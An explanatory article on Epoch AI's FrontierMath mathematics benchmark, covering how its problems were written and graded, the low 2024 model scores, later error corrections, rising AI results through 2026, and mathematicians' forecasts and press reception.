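# The FrontierMath paper of November 2024 and its reception

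## What is FrontierMath, and how were its problems made?

FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to compare AI models. It consists of original, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks trends in AI, built it with funding from OpenAI and help from more than 60 mathematicians. The institute announced it on 8 November 2024, alongside a paper by the mathematician Elliot Glazer and colleagues, *FrontierMath: A Benchmark for Evaluating Advanced Mathematical Reasoning in AI*. The problems range from computational number theory to category theory, and a typical one takes a specialist hours or days to solve. The leading models of the time solved fewer than 2 percent of them.

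Glazer is a set theorist with a Harvard doctorate who likes inventing puzzles. Epoch AI hired Glazer for the project in September 2024, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. The announcement, *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), reported tests on the problem set as it stood on 22 October, less than two months later, so work on collecting problems had presumably begun before Glazer arrived.

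FrontierMath was a response to two complaints about older mathematics tests. The first was that they had become too easy to measure much further progress. The best models already scored above 90 percent on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. The second was data contamination. Developers train language models on huge amounts of internet text, which can include published test problems and their solutions. Stephanie Pappas, in Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*, likened this to giving the model a cheat sheet. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether a model recalled a solution or reasoned its way to one. Harder problems would leave more room to measure progress, and new ones would have no solutions online to recall.

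### How a problem entered the set

Epoch AI paid contributors for each problem. In a job advertisement that does not name FrontierMath but closely matches it, *Question Writer, Math Benchmark (Contractor)*, it offered $300 for the easiest question it would accept and up to $1,000 for the hardest, on top of a monthly retainer. Anjana Ahuja gave the same maximum for FrontierMath by name in her Financial Times column *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?* (2025). The advertised job required doctoral-level mathematics, basic Python and experience with problems that need programming. Glazer told contributors to make the problems brutal, using any dirty trick they knew.

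Every problem had to be new. Contributors submitted each one with a full solution and proof through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and avoided online text editors. The advertisement also ruled out Slack, Discord, Google Drive and anything else that would store the text on a third party's servers, where it might end up in training data. The risk on any one platform may have been small, but a leak would have been hard to detect and impossible to undo. These precautions did not apply to OpenAI. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI owned the problems and could read most of the solutions.

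Epoch AI kept the problems secret, so outsiders could not examine them to judge what a score meant. It did release five samples with solutions at the launch. An Epoch AI researcher, replying to critics under the post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, later doubted that keeping the problems private was worth the effort of explaining the results indirectly.

Other mathematicians then checked that each problem's answer was right and its wording unambiguous, and looked for shortcuts that would let a solver skip the mathematics. A second review of a random subsample still found errors in about 1 problem in 20, an estimate that later proved far too low.

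Reviewers also assessed each problem's three difficulty ratings. *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* relays Glazer's explanation of them. "Background" is the level of knowledge a solver needs, from that of an advanced high-school student up to specialised research. "Creativity" is the number of hours an expert would need to find the key ideas, and "execution" is the number of hours needed to compute the answer after finding them. Because the hours are estimates of human effort, they may not reflect how hard a problem is for a model, which has been trained on more mathematics than any expert has read and can use a computer for long calculations.

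### Why each problem ends in an answer and not a proof

Epoch AI accepted only problems with a definite final answer, so that a script could mark each submission against the known solution without human judgement. The answer is either an exact integer or an object such as a matrix or a formula, written in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. Mathematicians mostly produce proofs, but marking proofs would have required finding specialists in the right fields to read several models' attempts at hundreds of problems at this level.

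Epoch AI required problems to be "guessproof", meaning that a solver who has not done the mathematics should have less than a 1 percent chance of answering correctly. Problem writers met this rule mainly by making the answer very large or structurally complicated. Bartosz Naskręcki, who wrote a problem with a 13-page solution for a later and harder part of the set, told Research in Poland (2025) that the answer was supposed to be a very large number for this reason.

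One of the public samples, which Epoch AI posted with its solution in *FrontierMath problems*, shows how an author can turn a piece of theory into such an answer. When the powers of 2 are divided by a prime number, the remainders repeat in a cycle, and so do the remainders of the powers of 3. The problem is based on the share of primes for which the cycle for 2 is longer. Mathematicians had shown that this share is above zero, assuming a generalisation of the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody had published its value. The author adjusted the definitions so that the calculation needs no unproved assumption, then asked for the first seven decimal places, written as a whole number. A solver could find the first few digits easily by counting over actual primes, but would need the theory to find the rest. The problem's author, commenting under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, had heard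 of models getting approximately correct answers, which receive no credit.

Evan Chen, who helps to grade the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly proof-writing contest for school students, explained FrontierMath's design by comparing it with that contest in a blog post also titled *FrontierMath* (Chen, 2024). He wrote that a good olympiad problem demands a new idea, takes little work once the solver has that idea, and requires no specialised knowledge. The last two properties exist because contestants have only pencil and paper and cannot look anything up. FrontierMath keeps the demand for a new idea but inverts the other two properties, since an AI model can run code and has absorbed much of the literature. Its problems can therefore use obscure theory and heavy computation freely.

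In Chen's view, this inversion also makes answer-only marking workable. When Olympiad problems have numerical answers, the answers tend to be easy to guess and hard to prove, so the contest has to mark the proof. Once the solver has a computer, a problem writer can ask for a number that only a correct algorithm will produce, and writing the algorithm stands in for writing the proof. Chen did not think the substitute was perfect, but found the organisers "pretty ruthless" about rejecting problems whose answer a solver might extrapolate from a few small cases.

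The reviewers did not catch every guessable problem. Glazer and his co-authors acknowledged one that a model could answer accurately after a few simple simulations, but they argued, in a passage quoted by Live Science, that the low overall scores showed that such guessing fails on the great majority of problems. One contributor, in a comment under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, called guessproofness "a critical design constraint" in their own work but thought that the problems "vary greatly in guessability". Guessproofness seems best treated as a standard that reviewers applied with uneven success, not as a measured property of each problem. The 2024 problems do not require a written proof, but Epoch AI has since added a separate collection, FrontierMath Erdős, in which a model must write a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

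### A sample problem: the degree-19 polynomial

Each of the five public sample problems comes from a different fifth of the difficulty range. Epoch AI grades this one "High-Medium", the second-hardest of the five grades.

The solver must find a polynomial p(x) of degree 19 for which the curve p(x) = p(y) breaks into at least three irreducible components (curves that do not split any further), not all of them straight lines. The polynomial must also contain only odd powers of x, have real coefficients, start with x¹⁹ and have −19 as the coefficient of x. The answer is the single number p(19).

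Every polynomial gives at least one piece, the line y = x. For most polynomials, the rest forms a single second piece. If complex numbers are allowed, p(x) = x¹⁹ gives 19 straight lines. The problem's wording excludes that polynomial, and the solver needs one that falls between these two cases.

Epoch AI's solution uses group theory to find the polynomial. For a typical number z, the equation p(x) = z has 19 solutions. Moving z around a closed loop may rearrange them. All the rearrangements that such loops can produce form a group, and the number of pieces of the curve depends on how this group acts on pairs of solutions. If the group can carry any pair to any other, the curve has only two pieces. Otherwise, because 19 is prime, a theorem William Burnside published in 1911 implies that the group is small, with a size that divides 19 × 18. The Riemann–Hurwitz formula then leaves only two cases.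 In one, the polynomial is x¹⁹. In the other, it is, apart from shifting and rescaling, the Chebyshev polynomial T₁₉, defined by T₁₉(cos θ) = cos 19θ.

The extra conditions fix the scale and give p(x) = 2T₁₉(x/2). This polynomial is much easier to check than to find. If x = 2 cos θ, then p(x) = 2 cos 19θ, which does not change when θ increases by a nineteenth of a full turn. The 18 nonzero shifts by multiples of that angle pair off to give nine curves, which together with the line y = x make ten pieces.

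The rest is arithmetic. The sequence starts with 2 and 19, and each later term is 19 times the previous term, minus the term before that, which gives 359, 6802 and so on. Counting the 2 as term zero, the answer is term 19, 1876572071974094803391179.

So the problem requires graduate-level algebra and geometry but almost no computing, unlike the sample problem about primes, whose solution includes a C++ program. Marking it is easy because the script only tests whether two integers are equal. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the test code that Epoch AI adopted after the paper. With this code, the model submits a short Python function that takes no input and must return the answer within 30 seconds.

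The answer is a 25-digit number, so no one will guess it by luck. But most of the published solution is a proof that no other polynomial would work, and the script doesn't check that part. A solver who remembers that Chebyshev polynomials split in this way, tries one and adjusts the scale will get full marks, though an IMO grader would also require the proof. Whether such a solver has "done the mathematics" is debatable, and the 1 percent rule doesn't settle it because that rule concerns blind or lazy guesses.

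### The tiers

Epoch AI now sorts the problems into numbered tiers. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes Tier 1 as roughly undergraduate level, Tier 2 as graduate level and Tier 3 as research level. In February 2025, these tiers held 20, 40 and 40 percent of the problems respectively. Epoch AI had announced a split of 25, 50 and 25 percent for the version of 26 November 2024, so the set became harder as it grew. Neither split exactly describes the October version used in the paper's tests.

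Epoch AI has also changed how it labels the problems' difficulty. On its current overview page, it describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and uses "research-level" only for Tier 4.

Tier 4 came after the November 2024 paper. By April 2025 Glazer had found that o4-mini, an OpenAI model, could solve around 20 percent of the existing questions, and he began collecting harder ones. Scientific American reported that the new contributors signed a non-disclosure agreement requiring them to communicate only through Signal, and that each earned $7,500 for a problem o4-mini could not solve. Thirty mathematicians finished the last batch over a weekend in Berkeley that May. Tier 4 then had 50 problems, in addition to the original 300. Corrections on 12 June 2026 reduced the counts to 43 and 295, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath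 Tier 4 (v2)*. The 2 percent figure from 2024 therefore applies to an early version of Tiers 1 to 3, while Tier 4 scores are for different problems.

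## What does the "under 2 percent" result show?

The "under 2 percent" figure comes from a handful of correct answers. Epoch AI tested six models from four companies. Each had a Python environment, where it could write code, read the output and revise its approach. Science reported in December 2024 that when a model struggled, the researchers prompted it with phrases such as "keep working" and "don't be afraid to execute your code". The models often submitted a wrong answer instead of stating that they couldn't solve the problem.

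Live Science published the six scores, rounded to whole percentages. Converting them into numbers of problems requires the size of the set, and accounts of that size differ. Science reported about 150 problems. The Systems Analysis wiki, a secondary source, lists 119 problems in the version of 22 October and 147 by 6 November.

The scores fit a set of 119 problems better than one of 147 or 150. Besiroglu and colleagues reported that the best models scored less than 2 percent, but the models' score also rounds to 2. Two correct answers out of 119 make 1.7 percent, which is below 2 and rounds to it. With 147 or 150 problems, two correct answers would round to 1 percent, and three would make at least 2.0 percent. Science may have given the size of the set at the time of the announcement.

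| Model | Developer | Reported score | Correct answers, if the set held 119 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 2% | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 2% | 2 |
| o1-preview | OpenAI | 1% | 1 |
| o1-mini | OpenAI | 1% | 1 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 1% | 1 |
| Grok-2 Beta | xAI | 0% | 0 |

If each model had one scored attempt per problem, that makes seven correct answers in 714 attempts.

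### How long did the models have?

Besiroglu and colleagues wrote that the set-up allowed "ample thinking time". Science reported that the models had 20 seconds to 1 minute per question. eWeek, a technology news site, wrote that the models failed "even after long hours of work". The eWeek account is the most doubtful, because Epoch AI said human experts need hours, and the writer may have applied that figure to the models.

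The other two accounts could both be true. Chat models of 2024 usually finished an answer within a minute if left alone, so the testers might have thought a limit of that length was enough. Science may also have mistaken the time models took for the time the researchers allowed, or a limit on each run of code for a limit on the whole problem. Epoch AI's later test code limits each run to 30 seconds. These explanations are guesses, which the two published descriptions neither confirm nor rule out.

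If Science's figure is even roughly right, the 2024 models could do far less work on each attempt than their successors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* allows up to a million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, per attempt. Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold in November 2025 because models were increasingly reaching it. A model that writes 100 tokens a second would produce only 6,000 in a minute.

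The way a test is set up can greatly change a model's score. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its model o3-mini solved 32 percent of the problems, while Epoch AI measured 11 percent. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold (the software around a model during a test), more computing power or a different subset of the problems. Glazer read the model's reasoning from the high-scoring run. The reasoning was extremely long, and the model was fairly good at catching its own errors and backtracking.

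It is unclear whether the six models of 2024 would have gained as much from a longer attempt. Some of them were not built to reason at length, and extra time may have produced more wrong answers. Still, Epoch AI later called the paper's tests "preliminary evaluations", and the 2 percent figure is best read as what those models scored in that set-up, not as the highest score they could have reached.

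### How much can so few correct answers show?

The scores are too low to rank the models. Glazer and his co-authors warned, as Live Science reported, that a single right answer has an outsize effect when scores are this low. In a set of 119 problems, one answer is worth 0.8 percentage points, which is the whole gap between GPT-4o and the two leaders.

All six models attempted the same problems, so a comparison of any two depends only on the problems that one solved and the other missed. Gemini solved two problems and Grok solved none. If the two models were equally good and luck decided which one solved each problem, the same model would solve both half the time. The result therefore doesn't show that Gemini was better at mathematics.

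These scores give only a rough estimate of a model's ability. A 95 percent confidence interval gives the range of underlying solve rates that fit a score reasonably well, treating the problems as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones. If the set held 150 problems, a model with 3 correct answers would have an interval of roughly 0.4 to 5.7 percent. A model with none correct could still have an underlying rate of up to about 2.4 percent, so the two ranges overlap. The ranges are similar with 119 problems, at 0.2 to 5.9 percent for two correct answers and up to about 3.1 percent for none.

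The low level of the scores is much clearer than their order. Even the upper ends of these ranges stay below 6 percent, against more than 90 percent on the older tests. No plausible amount of bad luck explains a gap of that size. (The intervals cover luck only. They make no allowance for a set-up that held the models back, or for faulty problems.)

The low overall score also limits how well the models can have done on the easiest problems. If a quarter of the October version's 119 problems were roughly undergraduate level, as in November's version, there were around 30 of them, and two correct answers would be at most 7 percent of those. The conclusion Live Science reported, that AI models lacked research-level mathematical reasoning, was true, but the models were also failing on problems well below that level. The test therefore gave almost no information about how far they were from solving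 the hardest problems. A model that had nearly solved a Tier 3 problem would have scored zero on it, the same as one that had made no progress.

The authors also warned that a correct answer did not prove correct reasoning. Their example was the problem mentioned earlier that a few simple simulations could settle, which a model had answered correctly. The models had so few correct answers that this one problem could account for half of a leading model's score. Because guessing can only raise a score, the reported figure is an upper limit on how many sound problems the models solved by doing the mathematics.

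### How many of the problems were faulty?

Faulty problems can push a score in the other direction. If the answer on file is wrong, a model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit.

Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from the second reviews of 2024 that about 1 problem in 20 was faulty. They called this comparable to the error rate in ImageNet, a widely used collection of labelled images, and said that Epoch AI was expanding its expert reviews and a scheme that rewarded people for finding errors.

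The estimate came from a small sample and perhaps from a narrow definition of an error. According to the Systems Analysis wiki, the reviewers looked at 35 problems and found two wrong answers, six cases of missing assumptions and two problems that were too easy to guess. Two in 35 is close to the published 1 in 20, so that figure may include only the wrong answers. If no problem had more than one defect, 10 of the 35 were defective, or 29 percent. Both rates are imprecise because the sample is so small. For wrong answers alone, the 95 percent interval runs from under 1 percent to about 19 percent.

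An early sign of trouble came in March 2025, when David Matolcsi, a former IMO silver medallist from Hungary, found a faulty formula in the public sample problem about the powers of 2 and 3, which is related to a conjecture by Emil Artin. For each cut-off x, which then grows without limit, the formula divided the number of all primes meeting the problem's condition by the number of primes up to x. The first number is probably infinite and the second is finite, so the ratio makes no sense. The formula should have divided the number of primes up to some bound t that meet the condition by the number of all primes up to t, and then let t grow.

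Matolcsi said spotting the fault took five minutes, although the problem had been public for four months. He inferred that few mathematicians had examined even the sample problems closely. He also doubted that a reader could work out the intended definition from the text.

Olli Järviniemi, who wrote the problem, thanked Matolcsi and agreed that the formula was nonsense, but thought it too strong to call the problem itself nonsense. He had heard of approximately correct answers from models, which suggested to him that they had basically understood what he meant. Epoch AI corrected the text. Järviniemi's reply is a fair defence of this problem, because the surrounding words make the aim fairly clear. It does less to answer Matolcsi's worry about scrutiny, because if an error survived that long in one of the few public problems, the private ones were presumably no more reliable.

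Epoch AI described three more errors in January 2026, each of a different kind or with a different effect:

- In one Tier 4 problem the grading code was at fault. Five versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had answered correctly without getting credit, and Epoch AI could simply mark their old answers again.
- Another Tier 4 problem had a faulty statement. Epoch AI corrected it and reran every model that had scored above 10 percent on the tier. Only two of them solved the corrected problem.
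- A public problem was also mis-stated. Several models had in fact found the right answer to the problem as written, 281718171540, which was not the answer that the author had in mind.

Much larger corrections followed that year. On 11 May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, but put the problems through a full human review before changing any scores. It released the corrected set, version 2, on 12 June. Epoch AI listed the changes by tier:

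| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

That is about eight times the rate Epoch AI estimated in 2024. Some of the difference may come from counting more kinds of error, but scores on any problem that needs correcting are in doubt.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the faults as "small but critical errors". The published list of changes gives their number but not their types. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a Substack commentary, attributes many of them to lost signs, off-by-one answers and mistakes in the checking code, but cites no source. This is plausible, since a single wrong sign can make a long exact answer wrong, and the January cases show that grading code could fail too.

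Other benchmarks have similar errors. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab put the error rate in GSM8K's grade-school problems at up to 5 percent, or 88 questions. They sorted benchmark errors into ambiguous questions, wrong answer keys and grading faults. FrontierMath has had at least ambiguous questions and grading faults. Reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam, another very hard test written by experts, verified 668 questions without changes and repaired 1,143. It seems that fewer people can check harder questions, and that each check takes more work.

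### What do the errors do to the 2 percent figure?

The most pessimistic assumption is that nobody could have got credit on any of the 128 faulty problems in Tiers 1 to 3. That would leave 172 usable problems out of 300, or about 57 percent. If the same share of the 2024 set was usable, a model that solved 2 percent of the whole set solved about 3.5 percent of the usable problems (2 divided by 0.57).

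The score therefore remains low even after allowing for both errors in the problems and luck. With 3 correct answers out of 86 usable problems (57 percent of 150), the 95 percent interval for the solve rate ends just below 10 percent. For the errors alone to have hidden a solve rate of 10 percent, four-fifths of the problems would have had to be unusable.

The real effect was probably smaller. A solver can sometimes work out what a badly worded problem means, as Järviniemi thought models had done with his, and still reach the recorded answer. An error can also help a model that makes the same mistake as the problem's author, though that can't have happened often because the answers are so long.

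Errors in the benchmark lower a strong model's score much more than a weak one's. On the same pessimistic assumption, a perfect solver would have scored only about 57 percent on the uncorrected set, and readers would have thought that more than two-fifths of the problems were still too hard for it. It would have lost 43 percentage points to the errors, while the leading models of 2024 lost about one and a half. Scores rose across the board when Epoch AI moved to version 2, which fits this account, and the ranking of the models stayed similar. Corrections can change a ranking more than that, as in the Stanford AI Lab work on GSM8K, where they moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

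These figures are estimates, because the 2024 test used an earlier and smaller set of problems than the one Epoch AI audited. The share of faulty problems in that earlier set could have been higher or lower than 43 percent. The early problems had been through fewer rounds of correction, but they may also have been simpler to check, since the set became harder as it grew. Either way, the 2024 scores could not have revealed the faults, because scores under 2 percent are too low to show whether the highest possible score was 57 percent or 100 percent.

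## What did Tao, Gowers and Borcherds say about the difficulty, and were they right?

Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers have both won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They read some of the problems before the launch and found them very hard. They were right that the problems are very hard for people. Tao also expected that AI would be unable to solve the hardest of the original problems for several years, but AI solved most of them in less than two.

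Besiroglu and colleagues quoted Tao and Gowers in the announcement. Tao called the problems "extremely challenging". He thought that, in the near term, anyone without a real expert in the field would need "a semi-expert like a graduate student in a related field" to solve them, perhaps with a modern AI and plenty of algebra software. Gowers said the problems he had looked at were outside his area and looked like "things I had no idea how to solve". He placed them at "a different level of difficulty from IMO problems".

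Both had seen only some of the research-level problems, which made up about a quarter of the set in November 2024, so their remarks don't describe the other three-quarters. Tao's forecast was also limited to that level. Wolf (2025), in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, quotes him as predicting that Tier 3 problems would "resist AIs for several years".

Richard Borcherds, a third Fields medallist, seems not to have commented publicly on how hard the problems are. His remarks to Epoch AI were about the future of mathematical research.

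### Were the problems hard for people?

Epoch AI tested the benchmark's difficulty in 2025 with a competition at MIT. About forty strong mathematics undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams. Each team had 4.5 hours, internet access and 23 problems, 16 of them from Tier 3. The average team solved 19 percent of the problems, and the eight teams together solved 35 percent.

The organisers chose problems that needed less background or suited the participants' fields. But Tier 3 made up a much larger share of the competition than of the full benchmark. A team working through the problems one at a time also had under 12 minutes for each, although an expert is supposed to need hours. After adjusting for the mix of tiers, Epoch AI estimated that humans would score between 30 and 50 percent on the whole benchmark, and thought they might do substantially better with more time.

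The problems were hard, but much of the difficulty came from the range of fields they covered. Tao made an exception for experts in the relevant field, and Gowers was looking at problems outside his own field. No mathematician knows every field that FrontierMath covers, so perhaps nobody could solve the whole set, even if each problem has someone who could solve it. Naskręcki, the Tier 4 contributor, told Research in Poland that he thought a mathematician with a doctorate would need at least a month to devise an approach to one of these problems, and that nobody in the world could solve all 50.

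The need for knowledge of many fields is less of an obstacle for a language model, whose training covers all of them. This may be one reason the medallists' sense of difficulty was a poor guide to what AI would find hard. In Epoch AI's *AI can now do math. But can it ask good questions?*, the number theorist Ken Ono said it was very difficult to predict which problems would be hard for AI.

### Did they stay hard for AI?

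The MIT competition also gave reason to doubt Tao's forecast. Without a graduate student's help, OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22 percent of the same 23 problems, slightly more than the average team, and took 5 to 20 minutes on each. The problems it solved may have been the easier ones, since at least one human team also solved each of them.

By October 2025 GPT-5 had solved 46 percent of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 at least once in 32 runs, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. The scores below, listed from oldest to newest, count a single run or a single final answer per problem.

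| System | Developer | Problem set | Tiers 1 to 3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | Version 1 | – | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Version 1 | 38% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | Version 1 | 50% | 38% |
| AI co-mathematician | Google DeepMind | Version 1 | – | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Version 2 | – | about 75% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Version 2 | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Version 2 | – | 98% |

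The first three rows come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, its version 1 results page and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026) describe the fourth, a system that divides work among several AI agents, in *AI co-mathematician*. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports Epoch AI's results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and the last score is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

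The 2026 corrections account for part of the jump between the two versions but can't explain most of it. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 had scored below 10 percent on Tier 4 as recently as early 2026, and the corrections affected only 38 percent of that tier.

Tao's forecast was about Tier 3 alone, but the published scores combine Tier 3 with the easier tiers. In the summer of 2026, less than two years after the launch, Claude Fable 5 missed only 13 percent of the combined set. Tier 3 made up about 40 percent of that set, so even if every miss was a Tier 3 problem, the model solved about two-thirds of the tier.

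It is reasonable to suspect that the models had seen the answers, because OpenAI can read most of the solutions. Epoch AI tested this by comparing GPT-5.4 Pro's scores on the problems OpenAI had access to with its scores on the holdout set, the problems whose solutions Epoch withholds from OpenAI. The model scored 52 percent on the accessible problems and 42 percent on the holdout set in Tiers 1 to 3, and 25 percent and 55 percent respectively in Tier 4. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Fable 5 is stronger evidence that models did not need to see the answers, because it solved 88 percent of Tier 4 and Anthropic has no such access.

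Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated in September 2026, meaning that the tier had become too easy to separate the best models. The Chinese technology site QbitAI, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), explained that some model had by then solved each problem at least once, and that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last one. GPT-6 Astra's own score was 97.6 percent, which matches 40 of the tier's 41 private problems. When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, all models together had solved three of its problems, relying on correct assumptions that they had not fully justified. Epoch AI had warned on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of the tier's problems for decades, but models took fourteen months to solve them all.

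Tao had given reasons for caution when Epoch AI interviewed the three medallists and Evan Chen. He said that in many research areas a model has only about a dozen relevant papers to learn from, and that the models of the time were bad at learning from failed approaches. The interviewees suggested recording mathematicians as they corrected their own mistakes, or using proof checkers to generate training material.

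Epoch AI added a method that none of them had mentioned, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded for chains of reasoning that work. OpenAI had already used this for o1, and according to QbitAI, the reasoning models that followed made Tiers 1 to 3 too easy. The backtracking that Glazer noticed in o3-mini's reasoning in early 2025 is close to the skill Tao had found missing.

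### Is solving the problems the same as doing research?

Epoch AI did not claim that it was. In the article about the interviews, it added its own caveat that solving the problems is "not quite the same as constructing original proofs".

Some mathematicians who wrote Tier 4 problems saw the difference in the models' work. Jay Pantone, who works in combinatorics, reviewed two solutions by GPT-5.2 Pro for Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Both were valid but used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Another problem writer thought that models kept failing on his problem because they made a plausible assumption and never tried to prove it. He had needed to prove it in his own research, and believed that a model that tried might discover that the truth was subtler. The last Tier 4 problem to be solved was also one of Pantone's, but QbitAI relayed that he found the model's solution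 to that one quite close to his own.

A more direct test is whether AI can settle open questions, which it began to do in 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) lists several cases. In May OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. In July Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with Claude Fable 5. OpenAI then reported that GPT-6 Astra had helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best of 240.

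Tao objected in a lecture that year that most evidence of this kind does not come from controlled experiments. People announce successes but not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate. FrontierMath Erdős gives a success rate on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all of them open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 unsolved ones for their interest and difficulty. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, with a budget of $300, 72 hours of working time and no human help.

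GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. Four other models, including Claude Fable 5, solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra raised its total to five, but the computing cost more than $220,000.

One of the five dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of 2 (1, 2, 4 and so on) work, and the largest of them is half of 2ⁿ. Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. GPT-6 Astra proved that the answer is no, because for suitable large n the largest number can be as small a fraction of 2ⁿ as one likes. The model found the proof during the official run, but the attempt cost $405, so it didn't count towards the score.

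The Erdős problems differ from the other FrontierMath problems in more than requiring proofs instead of answers, so the drop from 98 percent to 3 can't be attributed to that alone. Every FrontierMath problem has a solution that its author already knew, while nobody had solved the Erdős problems. Bloom also chose them from the problems left after AI had solved some of the others. And writing a proof in Lean can be a huge job. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance result, whose proof takes 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

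A project called First Proof offers a fairer comparison. Its problems came from mathematicians' own research, and the contributors had solved them but not published the proofs. Models answer in ordinary prose, and expert referees mark the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. Johannes Schmitt, whose team entered one of the systems, told Nature that in some of the failures the AI seemed to lack one last unexpected idea.

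Ten problems are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and pooling the results of four systems makes each look better than it is. Even so, the result suggests that models able to solve problems like those in FrontierMath can often prove new results too. They are much less reliable on questions that people have tried and failed to answer for decades. None of these tests requires a model to find a question worth answering, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider the harder part of much research.

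### The forecasts for research mathematics

In Epoch AI's interviews, all the mathematicians agreed that AI could in principle automate research. Gowers expected that AI would eventually be able to do everything a human mathematician does, but he gives no date in the published interviews. Borcherds thought AI would overtake humans at research "not in the next year, and almost certainly in the next 100 years", and settled on about ten years. When asked about AI doing research unassisted within three to four years, Tao answered, "I don't see that happening." He thought mathematicians would first need long experience of working alongside AI. He thought full automation might be possible within a decade, but only with investment on the scale of a "Manhattan project".

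Whether Tao was right depends on what counts as research. GPT-6 Astra worked on the Erdős problems without human guidance, and Bloom had picked only questions that would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved them. If proving such a theorem is research, AI was doing it unassisted within two years. But Bloom chose the questions, and mathematicians still have to work out which ideas in the proofs are new.

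Most mathematicians who use AI seem to be working in the mixed way that Tao expected. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25 percent of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4 percent in April. Only 6 percent credited it with a substantial research contribution.

Tao's opinion of the models has risen along with their scores. In September 2024 he compared working with one to advising a "mediocre, but not completely incompetent" graduate student. By March 2026 he was calling them "ready for primetime", according to Nicholson's *Terence Tao* (2026). He still expects people and AI to work together for a long time, as Hvylya reports in *Human-AI hybrids will dominate math far longer than people think, Tao says*. Gowers has since worried that if AI settles conjectures too quickly, researchers will miss the failed attempts through which they learn their trade, according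 to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics.

Borcherds's ten-year prediction runs until about 2034, so it is too early to judge its timing. He recalled strong chess players saying, decades earlier, that computers would soon stop improving because they did not understand the game, and he gave little weight to mathematicians who said the same about their own subject. His reasoning has held up well so far, at least on FrontierMath, where the models have not stopped improving.

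## How did journalists, AI researchers and mathematicians receive the paper?

Journalists who covered the launch all reported that the best models had solved under 2 percent of the problems, but drew different conclusions. Live Science wrote that mathematicians had "stumped" the models, and told readers that the problems were on Epoch AI's website, although only five sample problems were available there. Science saw the scores as a sign of how far AI was from disrupting mathematics. The Decoder's *AI benchmark FrontierMath exposes the relativity of measuring artificial intelligence* focused on the gap between these scores and the 90 percent that models reached on older tests. It argued that any test measures only narrow skills, and that companies spend millions tuning their models to the standard tests because high scores are good marketing.

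This was a safer reading than Science's, because scores this low can't show how far AI still had to go.

Scientific American drew the strongest conclusion from the scores. Its article on the Berkeley meeting of May 2025 said they showed that the earlier models, which it called "traditional", "lacked the ability to reason", and contrasted these models with o4-mini. But two of the six, o1-preview and o1-mini, were already reasoning models, which OpenAI had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Failing these problems is also weak evidence of an inability to reason, since Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he saw.

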